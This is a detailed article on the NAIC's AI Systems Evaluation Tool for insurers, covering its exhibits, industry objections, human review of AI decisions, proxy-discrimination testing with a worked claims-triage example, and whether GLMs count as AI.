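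Supporting a decision is hard to distinguish from augmenting it. The hypothetical summary tool supports the adjuster if it only condenses notes, but it would augment the decision if it ended each summary by recommending a denial. A fraud score is harder to classify, because a score of 92 out of 100 is only information, but many adjusters would treat it as advice. Even a plain summary can influence a decision by leaving out the one note that favours the customer.

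Coverager, a trade publication, notes that a single claims system may perform more than one of these functions, so the insurer has to explain precisely how it uses the system. For instance, a system might pay small claims automatically but only advise on large ones. Insurers classify their own systems, and they can keep a model out of the consumer columns by labeling it as support.

The chatbot presents a different problem, because it works without human intervention but isn't meant to decide anything. Suppose a customer asks whether the policy covers a rental car, the chatbot wrongly answers no, and the customer never files a claim. The customer has lost money, although the insurer never decided a claim. It is unclear whether this counts as direct consumer impact.

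### What insurers disputed and what changed

The American Council of Life Insurers kept pressing for a narrower test. In February 2026 its representative Karin Gyger asked regulators to delete "augment" from Exhibit A, according to NAIC minutes, arguing that the word could bring in essentially anything that helps with a decision about consumers. Deleting it would have removed the hypothetical claims model from the consumer columns, because an adjuster makes the final decision. Houdek kept the word, saying regulators wanted to collect as much information as possible during the pilot and might narrow the scope afterwards.

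Snyder, of the property and casualty insurers' association, had a related worry about the draft's references to "indirect" effects. Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff acknowledged that the distinction between direct and indirect effects can be unclear.

Version 5.0 keeps "augment" but adds a definition of direct consumer impact. The system's output must be able to create a final outcome for a consumer, such as a premium, an eligibility decision or a claim denial. Under the definition, the term has "less applicability" to internal analytics, model monitoring and back-office tools. This addresses part of the council's complaint, although "less applicability" is weaker than an exemption.

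The instructions for Exhibit A undo some of the improvement by keeping the broader test Gyger objected to. Under that test, a model counts if it augments or automates "decision-making related to consumers", even if it could not create a final outcome. A model that chooses who sees an advertisement would count under the instructions but probably not under the definition. Insurers will face this conflict in the first row of the table, where the NAIC's example is a marketing system that identifies potential customers.

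The separate term "Consumer Impact" is still confusing. In November 2025 regulators tied it to decisions subject to regulation, and version 5.0 defines it as such a decision made by an insurer. The definition describes a decision rather than an effect and doesn't mention AI, so it gives insurers little help in answering the inventory's question about a model's consumer impact.

Insurers also want a clearer boundary around AI itself. In February Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC asked regulators to limit "predictive models" to those that use machine learning, and in June she asked whether rules-based models were in scope. The definition of a predictive model in version 5.0 still covers those that use "algorithms and/or machine learning". But the drafters added a definition of an AI model, based partly on language from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which a model has to learn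 from data. (GLMs meet this test, though insurers and regulators still disagree about whether they belong in the Supplement.)

The new definition settles only half of Stephani's question. If an underwriter writes a rule that rejects drivers with three recent accidents and a program applies it, the program contains no AI model, because it learned nothing from data. It might still be an AI system, since the NAIC's definition covers machine-based tools whose outputs influence decisions. If so, the insurer would have to report an AI system that contains no AI models.

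In comments on version 2.0 published by the NAIC, the life insurers' council had also asked for a separate tool for financial examinations if regulators insisted on including them. Wilson-Bilik reported in June that companies still found some questions for financial examinations more relevant to market conduct. Regulators kept a single tool, but the new columns in Exhibit A separate the two subjects. Because regulators can tailor the form, a financial examiner could delete the consumer columns, and a market conduct examiner could delete the financial ones.

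## What an insurer must show about its governance

Regulators use Exhibit A to learn which AI an insurer uses and how risky the insurer thinks it is, and Exhibit B to learn how the insurer controls that AI. Exhibit B covers the insurer's AIS Program, the set of controls for responsible use that the Model Bulletin calls for. It comes in two forms, a checklist and a narrative with open questions. In version 5.0, the NAIC presents the forms as options but doesn't specify whether the regulator or the insurer chooses between them.

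### The narrative questions

The narrative begins with a request for the AIS Program itself. The insurer then explains who maintains the program, what the board is told about it and how often, and how the company assigns responsibility for AI. The insurer also describes how it checks whether the program and individual models are working, and how it changes them. It explains how it assesses a system's autonomy and whether anyone can reverse the system's actions.

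In June, three panelists from firms that advise companies told the working group what good answers might contain, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Wilson-Bilik said companies were making progress with board-level accountability, data policies, AI inventories, and monitoring for bias and invented output. Ruiz recommended teams that combine three "lines of defense": operations and technology staff; risk, compliance and legal staff; and internal auditors. Karlinsky said companies were reusing lessons from cybersecurity, where boards had already learned to take charge. Because of their work, the panelists may mostly see insurers that have decided to seek help.

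Regulators also ask how AI fits into the insurer's enterprise risk management, the company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, and into its Own Risk and Solvency Assessment. A financial examiner can compare the answer with the assessment summary that larger insurers already file. If a company reports that one model influences most of its claim payments but the summary doesn't mention AI, the examiner would have reason to ask why. At the working group's July meeting, R. Dale Hall of the Society of Actuaries called this part of the Supplement useful, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). California will go further by requiring insurers to assess how AI, climate risks and cyber threats could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

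Other questions concern the systems that matter most to customers or to the company's finances. In version 5.0, NAIC staff added that, for systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer should explain whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

The NAIC doesn't explain the question about staff cuts, but Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, gave a good reason for it in March. According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), he warned that a company that automates a process can lose the knowledge of the people who used to do it by hand. Those people may be the most likely to notice a wrong answer. Cuts also leave fewer reviewers. If the imaginary car insurer described earlier halved its team of adjusters after introducing its claims model,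 each remaining adjuster would have twice as many recommendations to check.

The insurer describes how it validates the systems it built and whether the testers are independent of the developers. Developers who test their own model can easily repeat the assumption that caused an error. The insurer answers similar questions about systems it bought. Version 5.0 adds a question on how the insurer makes sure it can explain models that recommend or make decisions. Hall suggested that transparency should cover a model's purpose, data, method, validation and history of changes. Lapham, of Colorado, also wanted to know when an insurer had decided against using a model, and why.

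An insurer might overlook the question about AI used by outside professionals, such as its actuaries, auditors and claims firms. Even if it has no AI of its own, it could depend on a model that its outside actuary uses to estimate reserves.

### A page number for every control

In the first part of the checklist, the insurer states whether it has adopted a written AIS Program, when it did so, how often it reviews the program, and what part the board or management played. The rest is a table of 16 items. For each, the insurer cites the document and page that describe its practice, or explains the practice separately if the program doesn't cover it. Staff added the page references in version 5.0 so that regulators could connect each answer to a document.

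Several items concern the law and customers, including how the insurer guards against unfair trade practices, protects personal data, tracks complaints about AI and tells people it uses AI. Others cover staff training, risk ratings, purchases from vendors and AI's effect on financial reporting.

The two forms share a title but differ in some of the topics they cover. Human involvement, independent testing and staff cuts appear only in the narrative, while training, complaints, privacy and notice to consumers appear only in the checklist. A regulator who sends only one form will miss the topics unique to the other, unless they add their own questions.

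Insurers and regulators argued over the checklist's wording before the pilot. On 9 February, staff presented a draft that replaced "ensure" with "evaluate" in several questions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). An insurer can show that it evaluated a risk but can't honestly promise that nothing will go wrong. "Ensures" still appears in two rows of version 5.0, one on legal compliance and one on the transparency of vendors' systems.

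Eight days later Snyder, of the property and casualty insurers' association, asked regulators to replace a reference to the ethical use of AI with one to state and federal law, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). The checklist now refers to the law and doesn't mention ethics. Snyder was also concerned about having to link complaints to particular AI systems, but the checklist still has a row on complaints. Making that link is difficult because a customer who complains about a low offer rarely knows whether a model suggested it.

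### What would show that a control works

An insurer that completes the checklist has shown that it has written policies, but two companies with the same policy can have very different governance in practice. Imsirovic's presentation on 13 August was largely about what else a company should be able to show. He said the presentation did not change how AM Best rates insurers, and his slides, published by the NAIC (2026), include a disclaimer that the examples are not a checklist or scoring tool. He distinguished documentary governance, in which a company answers questions with policies, from operational governance, in which it answers with evidence.

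The right evidence depends partly on the type of AI:

| Type of AI | What can go wrong | Evidence that controls work |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Discriminatory or unexplained decisions at scale; drift that distorts pricing or reserves | Monitoring that led to a change in the model's use; independent validation; explanations of adverse decisions |
| Generative | Invented facts in summaries; leaks of private data | Closer review of more important outputs; retesting after vendor updates; working limits on where policyholders' data can go |
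| Agentic | Unauthorised actions; errors that compound before anyone notices; actions that staff can't undo | Tested permissions; full logs; a tested way to stop the system and undo its actions; a person with authority to override it |

For a predictive model, Imsirovic would look for evidence that the company acts on its monitoring. If monitoring shows that a pricing model has drifted, the company should have adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. He called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to a change. With generative AI, the company should also know which prompts it uses, or it will struggle to explain the output. With an agent, the level of approval should depend on the action, since looking up a policy is much less risky than changing its coverage or issuing a payment. An agent that reads claim notes, scores them for fraud and then pays the claim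 needs all three kinds of control.

The type of AI doesn't determine how much is at stake, however. Imsirovic named five factors that should lead an insurer to govern a system more closely:

- how important the decision is to a consumer or to the company's finances
- how much the system can do on its own
- how hard it is to explain a particular result or action
- how quickly the system can change, whether through gradual drift or a sudden vendor update
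- how much the insurer depends on a third party, and whether it can test or override the system itself

Most of these resemble the considerations in the Model Bulletin. The main addition is the speed of change, which Exhibit B covers only indirectly, through questions about how often the company tests its systems.

When Houdek asked where companies struggle most, Imsirovic said that too many add AI tools without redesigning the work around them. Typically a trial goes well, more people start using the tool, and the company realises only later that it never updated the process or decided who was accountable. He said a well-designed predictive model used in these conditions can be riskier than a more advanced system that the company has integrated properly. Exhibit B includes a question on how the insurer integrates its AIS Program throughout the organisation, but a company could answer it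 with little more than an organisation chart.

Imsirovic was most concerned about insurers that are new to AI. Companies that started earlier have had time to develop their controls and tend to have higher ratings and established risk management. Newcomers may also start with more powerful tools. He cited a review by the UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, of more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65 percent. The number of servers through which agents can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures suggest what insurers will be able to buy, though they aren't specific to insurance.

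In four areas, Imsirovic said, a company should be able to show more than a policy:

- an AI inventory that covers each system's decisions and autonomy
- the tests and approvals a system passed before launch, and what the company did when monitoring later found a problem
- an example of a person challenging a system's result, changing it or stopping the process
- the ability to notice a vendor's change, test its effect, and stop the system or return to a safe version

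Exhibit B touches on all four, but it mostly consists of requests to "discuss" the company's practices or point to a page. It has no standard request for logs, completed test reports or examples of human intervention.

### "A human is in the loop"

Doug Ommen of Iowa told Imsirovic that regulators were getting different responses to their own structured questions. He asked whether insurers were starting to write down standard policies and procedures or were still mostly explaining them in meetings. Imsirovic replied that the most consistent answer he hears about governance is that a human is in the loop, meaning a person reviews the system's work or can step in. When Ommen asked whether this appeared in written procedures, Imsirovic said it mostly came up in conversation, though some insurers may have procedures he hasn't seen.

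The answer gives little information about how well the person reviews the work. Imsirovic said a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question a result. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) suggests that a review that always ends in approval may be just a "procedural click". The article is written from the viewpoint of a company that sells AI software for claims letters. In March the lawyer Scott Kosnoff of Faegre Drinker had warned regulators about "human drift", in which reviewers become stressed or complacent, cut corners and rely too much on the machine. According to NAIC minutes (2026), Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld of the consultancy PwC also cautioned the innovation committee that month against relying on humans in the loop, because people are imperfect too.

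Human reviewers are also inconsistent without AI. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society pointed out in July that different examiners may reach different outcomes on the same claim. To find out whether its reviewers improve a system's decisions, an insurer therefore has to compare the results with and without human review.

In Microsoft's presentation to the innovation committee on 14 August, DeMarco's slides listed automated claims processing as working if a person handles adverse decisions, and fully autonomous claims as not ready. DeMarco said an AI system first settled a claim alone in 2023, paying for a stolen bicycle in the United Kingdom after two seconds. Mistakes in small payments like this one cost the insurer money, while a wrongful denial hurts the customer, so it makes sense to concentrate reviewers on denials.

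DeMarco also argued that AI can't provide judgment because it lacks abductive reasoning, the ability to infer the most likely explanation for a set of facts. This is a weak basis for a rule. Yaworsky described a health insurer whose almost fully automated process outperformed the usual one with human reviewers, which is a counterexample if the comparison was sound. DeMarco replied mainly that customers under stress want to talk to people. When a car insurer let AI take the first report of a claim, 35 percent of customers immediately asked for a representative. But he also mentioned studies in which human decision-makers did worse later in the day.

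A person in the loop can therefore serve two purposes, catching the system's errors and giving the customer someone to talk to. A reviewer may check every denial but never speak to a customer, and a sympathetic call centre employee may be unable to change the decision. Ellsworth described the second problem to the June panel as "nobody home", meaning that no one the customer can reach understands the system well enough to help. Wilson-Bilik suggested Colorado's AI law as a model because it requires companies to designate a trained person with the authority to override important automated decisions. In Exhibit B the regulator asks only whether there is a human in the loop, and version 5.0 doesn't define the phrase.

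Human review also becomes harder as systems do more. DeMarco states in the slides that traditional human review "will not scale alone" and recommends adding documentation, monitoring and supervision assisted by AI. Microsoft sells tools for this, and the slides name several, but the problem exists regardless of its products. Wilson-Bilik likewise called human involvement in agentic AI a difficult and emerging challenge.

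Stolyarov, of Nevada, asked the June panel about a possible solution: a test environment in which an agent can work but can't permanently change anything until a person approves the result. Ruiz had not yet seen a company move smoothly from a test environment to a live system. This arrangement would prevent irreversible mistakes only if the approver had time to examine the result.

### Good paperwork and what examiners can check

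The main weakness of Exhibit B is that an insurer can do well on it by writing good documents. A company could buy a template policy with a page for each of the 16 items, fill in the page numbers and never change how its adjusters work. A small insurer whose only actuary carefully checks every model might have much less to cite. Anthony Habayeb, of the AI governance company Monitaur, told regulators in March that governance is a larger burden for regional and smaller insurers. The checklist partly addresses this by letting companies describe practices that their AIS Program doesn't mention.

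The documents are still useful to an examiner because they contain claims the examiner can check. If a policy requires staff to retest a model after every vendor update, the examiner can ask for the date of the last update and the retest report. Colton Schulz of North Dakota argued in February that examiners should audit a model's inputs and outputs in the context of its use, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

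Suppose the imaginary car insurer answers that an adjuster reviews every recommendation from its claims model. Last year, adjusters changed 120 of the 12,000 recommendations, or 1 percent. The company could give one of the 120 as the example of human intervention that Imsirovic wanted, but this wouldn't show whether the review works. The low rate might mean that the model is accurate or that the adjusters approve whatever it recommends.

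To find out, the examiner could have an independent adjuster estimate 200 of the claims without seeing the model's figures. If those estimates differed substantially from the model's on 20 claims, but the company's adjusters had changed only two, the examiner would have reason to doubt the review. Adjusters also disagree with one another, as Liu noted, so the examiner would need a second independent adjuster to show how much disagreement is normal. This would take far more work than reading a policy, but it would test the control the company relies on most.

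Financial analysts rarely test anything themselves, so not every inquiry allows for this kind of work. Michael Humphreys said in March that Pennsylvania would use the tool in financial analysis. Good paperwork is likely to help an insurer most there, unless an analyst refers the matter to examiners. Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC's staff told regulators at the same March meeting that insurance departments need enough people with the right expertise to review reports, follow up on risks and enforce consequences.

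Follow-up also depends on what the company recorded at the time. An examiner can recalculate a claim months later if the photos and the estimate are still on file. But if an AI agent altered a claim record without leaving a log, the examiner may not be able to tell what it changed or whether anyone approved it.

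## How high-risk models and their data are examined

Exhibit B covers an insurer's AI controls in general. Regulators use Exhibit C to ask about individual models and Exhibit D to ask what data went into them. An examiner who suspects that a particular model treats some customers unfairly would rely mainly on these two questionnaires.

### Fifteen requests about one model

The insurer first identifies the model by its name, version number, purpose, type and launch date. Ken Allen of California raised the issue of version numbers in his comments on version 2.0 of the tool, which appear in the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*. A vendor's update can change how a model behaves without changing its name, so a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

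The insurer then explains whether it built the model, bought it from a vendor or did some of both. Since version 3.0, regulators have added a question about whether the vendor developed the model specifically for the company and whether the company can modify it. These answers affect which remedies are realistic. An insurer that built its own model can remove an input that causes unfair results, but one that licenses the model may have to persuade the vendor to remove the input or stop using the model.

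Four requests concern risk. The insurer gives its own rating of the model's risk, describes how the model could harm consumers, and states whether the model automates, augments or supports decisions. It also lists the model's limitations, such as uses or data unlike what it was trained on. For example, a repair-cost model trained only on photos of ordinary cars might be unreliable for motorcycles.

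The most demanding request is for the insurer to discuss how it tests the model's outputs for accuracy, drift, unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination, how it validated the model before launch, and how it has monitored the model since. The insurer gives the date of the last test separately. In version 2.0 this request was little more than a list of terms, and Julie Lederer of Missouri asked what regulators wanted to know.

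The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) wanted to delete the request. It argued in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), a letter with a marked-up draft, that testing is not required. Regulators expanded the request instead. ACLI has a point, since the Model Bulletin only encourages testing. But the law forbids unfair discrimination, and an insurer that has never tested a model will struggle to show that it complies.

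Insurers got the word "bias" replaced with "unfair discrimination", after losing the same argument over the Bulletin. The new wording makes it easier for a company that finds a large difference between two groups to decide the difference is lawful and leave it out of its answer.

The remaining requests cover the model's financial effect on the company, how the company reviews the model for compliance with the law, and any past action by regulators over its use, including fines, informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans. Details of past action could alert an examiner to a problem that another state has already found, although the insurer only has to answer "to the extent permitted by law".

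### The company sets the criteria for high risk

Exhibit C is for high-risk models, but the NAIC lets each insurer set its own criteria for high risk. It gives examples, such as automated decisions that could unlawfully harm consumers, and says insurers should consider materiality. It doesn't list uses that are always high-risk or provide a common scale, so two insurers could rate the same model differently, as they could under the Model Bulletin. Insurers also have a reason to choose a lower rating, because a high one may bring 15 more requests.

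Regulators can check the ratings against the insurer's answers to Exhibit A. Under the instructions, the insurer must also complete the form for each model "requested", so an examiner can ask about a model the company rated low if the inventory lists and describes it accurately.

ACLI's markup would have made Exhibit C much narrower by limiting it to direct effects on consumers and, as with Exhibit A, leaving out algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions.

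### Twenty-five types of data

In Exhibit D, the insurer goes through a table of 25 types of data. Some are common in insurance, such as past losses, weather and vehicle details. Others are more sensitive, including medical information, facial analysis, social media, income, education and criminal convictions. One row covers reasonable accommodations a customer requested or received, which could reveal a disability. The regulator can use the last row to ask about any other unusual data.

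For each type of data, the insurer explains how the model uses it and whether it came from inside the company or from an outside vendor, which the insurer must name. If the insurer didn't use that type to develop the model, it leaves the row blank. The regulator can also ask for a data dictionary, which defines each variable.

Age, gender and race share one row, although the rules for them differ. ACLI asked for a separate category because insurers are allowed to use age and gender. An entry could also mean that the company used race only to check the model for discrimination. A blank isn't reassuring either, because a company without data on race can't have compared results by race. An examiner should therefore read the explanation before drawing conclusions from this row.

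Version 5.0 has a new space at the top for the names of the models that use the data. NAIC staff added it to replace a column for entering this information in every row. This saves work, but if a company lists four models at the top, the examiner may not be able to tell which of them uses ZIP codes. Requesting a separate form for each model would solve this.

### How a permitted input can stand in for race

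A model can discriminate by race without receiving any data on race. For example, an insurer might train a model on its past fraud investigations. If investigators looked harder at claims from certain neighbourhoods, they would have found more fraud there, and the model would learn to treat those ZIP codes as risky. If most residents are Black, the model will flag more Black customers, even if they are no more likely than others to commit fraud. Deleting race from the data doesn't prevent this, because ZIP codes carry much of the same information.

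Birny Birnbaum, who directs the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, has long pressed the NAIC to deal with such proxy discrimination. Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, reports Birnbaum's argument that proxy discrimination is unfair in both senses that insurance law recognises, because the difference in treatment has no basis in risk and falls on a protected group. Birnbaum describes disparate impact as a related problem, in which a factor helps predict claims but also perpetuates the effects of past discrimination. Credit history could involve either problem. Disputes over disparate impact are harder to settle because removing a factor that predicts claims makes the model less accurate, whereas removing a pure proxy barely affects its accuracy.

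Some rules restrict particular proxies. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites Washington State, where regulators moved to restrict credit-based insurance scores because the scores may act as proxies for race and socioeconomic status. A federal law on genetic information also covers family medical history, from which an insurer could infer genetic risk. Exhibit D would show an examiner that a model uses such data, but not whether the data act as a proxy.

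Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe a statistical test for this. An auditor fits two equations to the prices that a model produces, shown here in simplified form:

- price = a + b × (suspected proxy) + c × (legitimate rating factors)
- price = a′ + b′ × (suspected proxy) + k × (protected group) + c′ × (legitimate rating factors)

If b′ differs from b, the suspected proxy accounted for part of the difference between groups in the first equation. Huang and Hooker flag the factor if the change is statistically significant and more than 10 percent of b, a threshold they chose themselves.

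But the test can miss a proxy. If the auditor's first equation included every input in the form the model uses, it would predict the prices perfectly. Adding the protected group would then change nothing, even if the model used ZIP codes as a substitute for race. The auditor could avoid this by running the same comparison on the outcomes the model learned from, such as past findings of fraud.

### A hypothetical claims-triage model

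Suppose the imaginary car insurer from the earlier examples buys another model, which gives each new claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. The company pays claims within a week if they score below 70 and sends the rest to an investigator, who takes about six weeks and makes the final decision. The company rates the model as moderate risk, but an examiner notices it in the inventory and asks for Exhibits C and D.

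| Subject | Company's answer | Useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Version and last test | Version 4.2 launched in March; last test in January | Has anyone tested version 4.2? |
| Origin | Bought from a vendor; the company can change only the cut-off score | Would the vendor retrain the model if asked? |
| Risk rating | Moderate, because an investigator decides | What is the rating before controls? |
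| Role | Support | Why "support", if the score determines who waits six weeks? |
| Testing | 93 percent accurate; no unfair discrimination found | Which groups did the company compare, and on what measure? |
| Legal review | The vendor confirms that the model doesn't use race | What did the company check itself? |
| Past regulatory action | None | None needed |
| Data (Exhibit D) | Photos, past losses, vehicle details, insurance scores and ZIP codes, with the vendor as the source | What do ZIP codes add to the model's accuracy? |

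The answers on testing and ZIP codes deserve the most attention. To check them, the company has investigators examine 1,000 randomly chosen claims, whatever their scores. Otherwise, the company would learn about fraud only in the claims the model flagged. We assume for now that the company knows which of two racial groups each customer belongs to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 800 | 200 |
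| Fraudulent claims | 40 | 10 |
| Fraudulent claims the model flagged | 32 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
| Honest claims | 760 | 190 |
| Honest claims the model flagged | 38 (5%) | 19 (10%) |

The company's figure of 93 percent accuracy is right, since the model classified 933 of the 1,000 claims correctly. Fraud is equally common in both groups, and the model catches the same share of it in each. But an honest customer in group B is twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. If a fifth of the company's 12,000 claims a year come from group B, about 228 honest customers in that group wait six weeks, compared with 114 if the model treated them like group A.

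The examiner could then ask the vendor to retrain the model without ZIP codes and run it on the same claims. Suppose the new version flags 11 honest claims from group B instead of 19, still flags 38 from group A, and catches 38 of the 50 fraudulent claims instead of 40. Most of the gap would be gone, and the model would catch only two fewer fraudulent claims. This would be good evidence that ZIP codes had acted largely as a proxy. If the new version caught only 20 fraudulent claims, the company would have a much better argument for keeping ZIP codes.

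The sample is too small to measure the gap precisely. The observed difference is 5 percentage points, but its 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. An examiner who allows a gap of up to 3 points couldn't tell whether the model was acceptable. With four times as many claims and the same error rates, the interval would be about 3.1 to 6.9 points, and the model would fail.

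### When the insurer doesn't know customers' race

Insurers often have no data on race, so they may have to infer it. A common method combines the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood with how common their first name and surname are in each racial group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested this method on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The method labelled about a third of Black voters as white. Of the people it labelled as Black, 74 percent had reported being Black.

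Such errors tend to hide differences because they mix the groups together. In the hypothetical test, suppose a quarter of the customers labelled as group B belonged to group A. If the model flagged 5 percent of the mislabelled customers' honest claims, the measured rate for group B would fall from 10 to 8.75 percent.

The errors can also exaggerate a difference. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and gender. The price gap between Black and white voters was 29 percent larger with inferred race than with self-reported race, although mislabelling alone would have made it look 36 percent smaller. The method uses location to guess race, and location also affects prices, so its errors are correlated with prices. For Asian voters, the measured gap was 14 percent too small.

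These figures come from average prices for a standard driver in one state, so other insurers can't use them to correct their own results. But they give examiners a reason to ask how a company inferred race and how often the method is wrong, because a company that reports no difference between inferred groups may still have one between actual racial groups.

### No required test and no pass mark

The insurer decides whether and how to test a model for unfair discrimination. The NAIC doesn't prescribe a fairness measure, a list of groups to compare or a maximum acceptable difference. Insurers have many options because researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) mentions several, including individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, and equalized odds, which concerns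 error rates like those in the triage example.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose 5 percent of group A's claims and 10 percent of group B's were fraudulent. A model that flagged 5 percent of honest claims and 80 percent of fraudulent ones in each group would have equal error rates. But it would send 12.5 percent of group B's claims to an investigator, compared with 8.75 percent of group A's, so an insurer could report whichever comparison looked better.

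The formula for statistical uncertainty can affect a test's result as much as the choice of definition. Huang and Hooker applied their proxy test to price quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. They flagged none of the insurers using the standard formula, but with their corrected formula the proxy effect was statistically significant for all 34 and large enough to flag for 16. (An earlier passage in the paper says the correction made the result significant for only 17.) The standard formula overstates the uncertainty because it treats the test's two equations as independent, although the auditor fits both to the same prices.

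Huang and Hooker also compared prices after accounting for risk and for whether a ZIP code was in Chicago. At every insurer, drivers in ZIP codes with mostly minority residents paid $34 to $158 a year more than those in comparable white ZIP codes. The quotes were for one standard driver, and the measure of risk was a state average that the industry disputes, so the results don't prove that any particular insurer discriminated. But they show that an examiner can learn little from an answer of "no significant difference" without knowing how the company calculated it.

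Huang and Hooker recommend choosing the measure, the acceptable gap and the sample before looking at the data. An insurer would pass only if the whole confidence interval were within the acceptable range, and fail only if the whole interval were outside it. Any other result would count as insufficient information. This rule would stop an insurer from passing just because it tested too few customers, as could happen with the 1,000 claims in the hypothetical test.

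Consumer representatives have criticised the NAIC for giving so little direction. Birnbaum told Hilton that the Model Bulletin tells insurers to obey the law, which they already know they must do, but doesn't explain how. This criticism largely applies to Exhibit C as well. According to the NAIC, commenters on version 2.0 also asked for end-to-end testing of automated processes and accessible ways for consumers to seek redress. Exhibit C still focuses on the model's outputs, so it might not reveal that investigators take twice as long over group B's claims. None of its 15 requests is about how a customer can challenge a result.

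One reason for the flexibility is that regulators disagree about what they would be testing for. Kathleen Birrane, who led the NAIC's innovation committee as Maryland's commissioner, told Hilton there was a "fundamental disagreement among regulators" about proxy discrimination and that a bulletin addressing it would not have passed. Ommen's argument against a model law, that regulators should first learn more from the questionnaires, also applies to a required test.

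A single pass mark would also be hard to justify for models as different as one that prices life insurance and one that a car insurer uses to score fraud risk. But regulators could require more detail without prescribing a test. They could ask each insurer to report the measure it used, the groups it compared, the sample size, the gap it found and the largest gap it would accept. An insurer that hadn't tested could say so. Comparing the answers would then help regulators decide whether a common standard is feasible.

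### Whether to keep Exhibit D

ACLI has been asking regulators to delete Exhibit D since at least December 2025. In a July 2026 letter published by the NAIC, it argued that the form requires companies to collect a lot of information by hand and has little regulatory value. It also said the form covers outside data and data governance, which other NAIC projects already address. If regulators keep Exhibit D, ACLI wants them to limit it to systems "determined to be 'high risk.'"

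Other insurers have raised similar objections. NAMIC called the exhibit premature because the NAIC had not yet agreed on how to regulate vendors. A member of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said it might not know the details of the data in a model it licenses. This problem is greatest for generative AI, because companies that build on another developer's large model often can't find out what data that model was trained on.

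Some of these complaints have led to changes. Earlier drafts had a column on how the company uses each type of data throughout its insurance operations. ACLI objected that this would cover data unrelated to AI, and in version 5.0 the column is about how the AI model uses the data.

Other projects overlap only partly with this one. The draft vendor framework covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, so it would not apply to the triage model or to anything a life insurer uses. ACLI has also suggested leaving questions about data to the NAIC's privacy group, but privacy rules mainly govern how a company may collect and share personal information. An insurer could obtain a customer's ZIP code properly and still use it in a model that discriminates.

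Limiting Exhibit D to high-risk models would reduce the work considerably, but it would make the insurer's own risk ratings more important. The hypothetical insurer rated its triage model as moderate risk, so an examiner bound by that limit would not have learned from Exhibit D that the model used ZIP codes. It would be better to request Exhibit D only for models the examiner selects from the inventory, whatever their rating. If the insurer answers that it doesn't know what data a vendor's model was trained on, the examiner still learns something important about how well the company can check the model for discrimination.

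## Whether traditional pricing models should count as AI

In the July 2026 letter that criticised Exhibit D, the life insurers' council, ACLI, also asked regulators to leave predictive models with transparent structures out of all four exhibits, according to the text published by the NAIC. At a minimum, ACLI wanted to exclude generalized linear models (GLMs), which insurers have used to set prices for decades. If GLMs count as AI, a company with no other machine learning still has to report its pricing models, but excluding them could lead examiners to overlook the formulas that determine what many customers pay.

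### How a GLM sets a price

A GLM predicts the average value of an outcome, such as the number of claims a driver makes in a year, from facts about the customer. Its general form is:

g(E[Y]) = β0 + β1x1 + … + βkxk

Y is the outcome and E[Y] is its expected value. Each x is a fact about the customer, for example 1 for a young driver and 0 for anyone else. Each β is a coefficient. The link function, g, connects the sum on the right to the prediction on the left. The modeller chooses the variables, the link and a probability distribution for the outcome, often the Poisson distribution for claim counts. The computer then finds the coefficients that make the past data most likely.

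Pricing models commonly use the natural logarithm as the link. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

E[Y] = e^β0 × e^(β1x1) × … × e^(βkxk)

Suppose a standard driver makes 0.05 claims a year, so β0 is about −2.996. A coefficient of 0.405 for young drivers becomes a multiplier of 1.5, and a coefficient of 0.182 for one territory becomes 1.2. The model predicts 0.05 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.09 claims a year for a young driver who lives there. If a second GLM predicts an average claim of $6,000, the expected cost is $540 a year, before expenses and profit. Anyone with the list of multipliers can check this on a calculator.

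But the model can find only the patterns its structure allows. If young drivers in this territory actually make 0.12 claims a year, and the predictions for the other three groups are right, a formula with one multiplier for age and one for territory can't fit all four groups. A person would have to notice the problem and add a third multiplier, of about 1.33, for young drivers in that territory.

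A model built from decision trees could find this pattern automatically. It might first split drivers by age and then split only the young ones by territory, because those splits improve its predictions. Insurers can combine hundreds of such trees. The combined model may predict claims better than a GLM, but it can't be reduced to a short list of multipliers.

Generalized additive models (GAMs), which ACLI also wants to exclude, are in between. The modeller still chooses the variables and adds up their effects, but the computer learns a curve for each variable instead of a single coefficient. For example, the curve for age could show risk falling quickly between 18 and 25 and rising again after 75.

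### The case for leaving GLMs out

At the working group's 22 July meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada argued against counting generalized linear models (GLMs) as AI, according to NAIC minutes. Stolyarov described GLMs as static and deterministic because people prescribe the assumptions, structure and input data, which essentially determine the output. On this view, true AI works in ways people can't precisely predict. A GLM also does its arithmetic exactly, whereas a large language model may get only the first few digits right unless prompted to calculate precisely.

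Stolyarov cited the definitions in the 2021 car insurance survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), but the NAIC's later health insurance survey counted generalized linear models (GLMs) as AI. The NAIC's past practice therefore doesn't settle whether GLMs should count.

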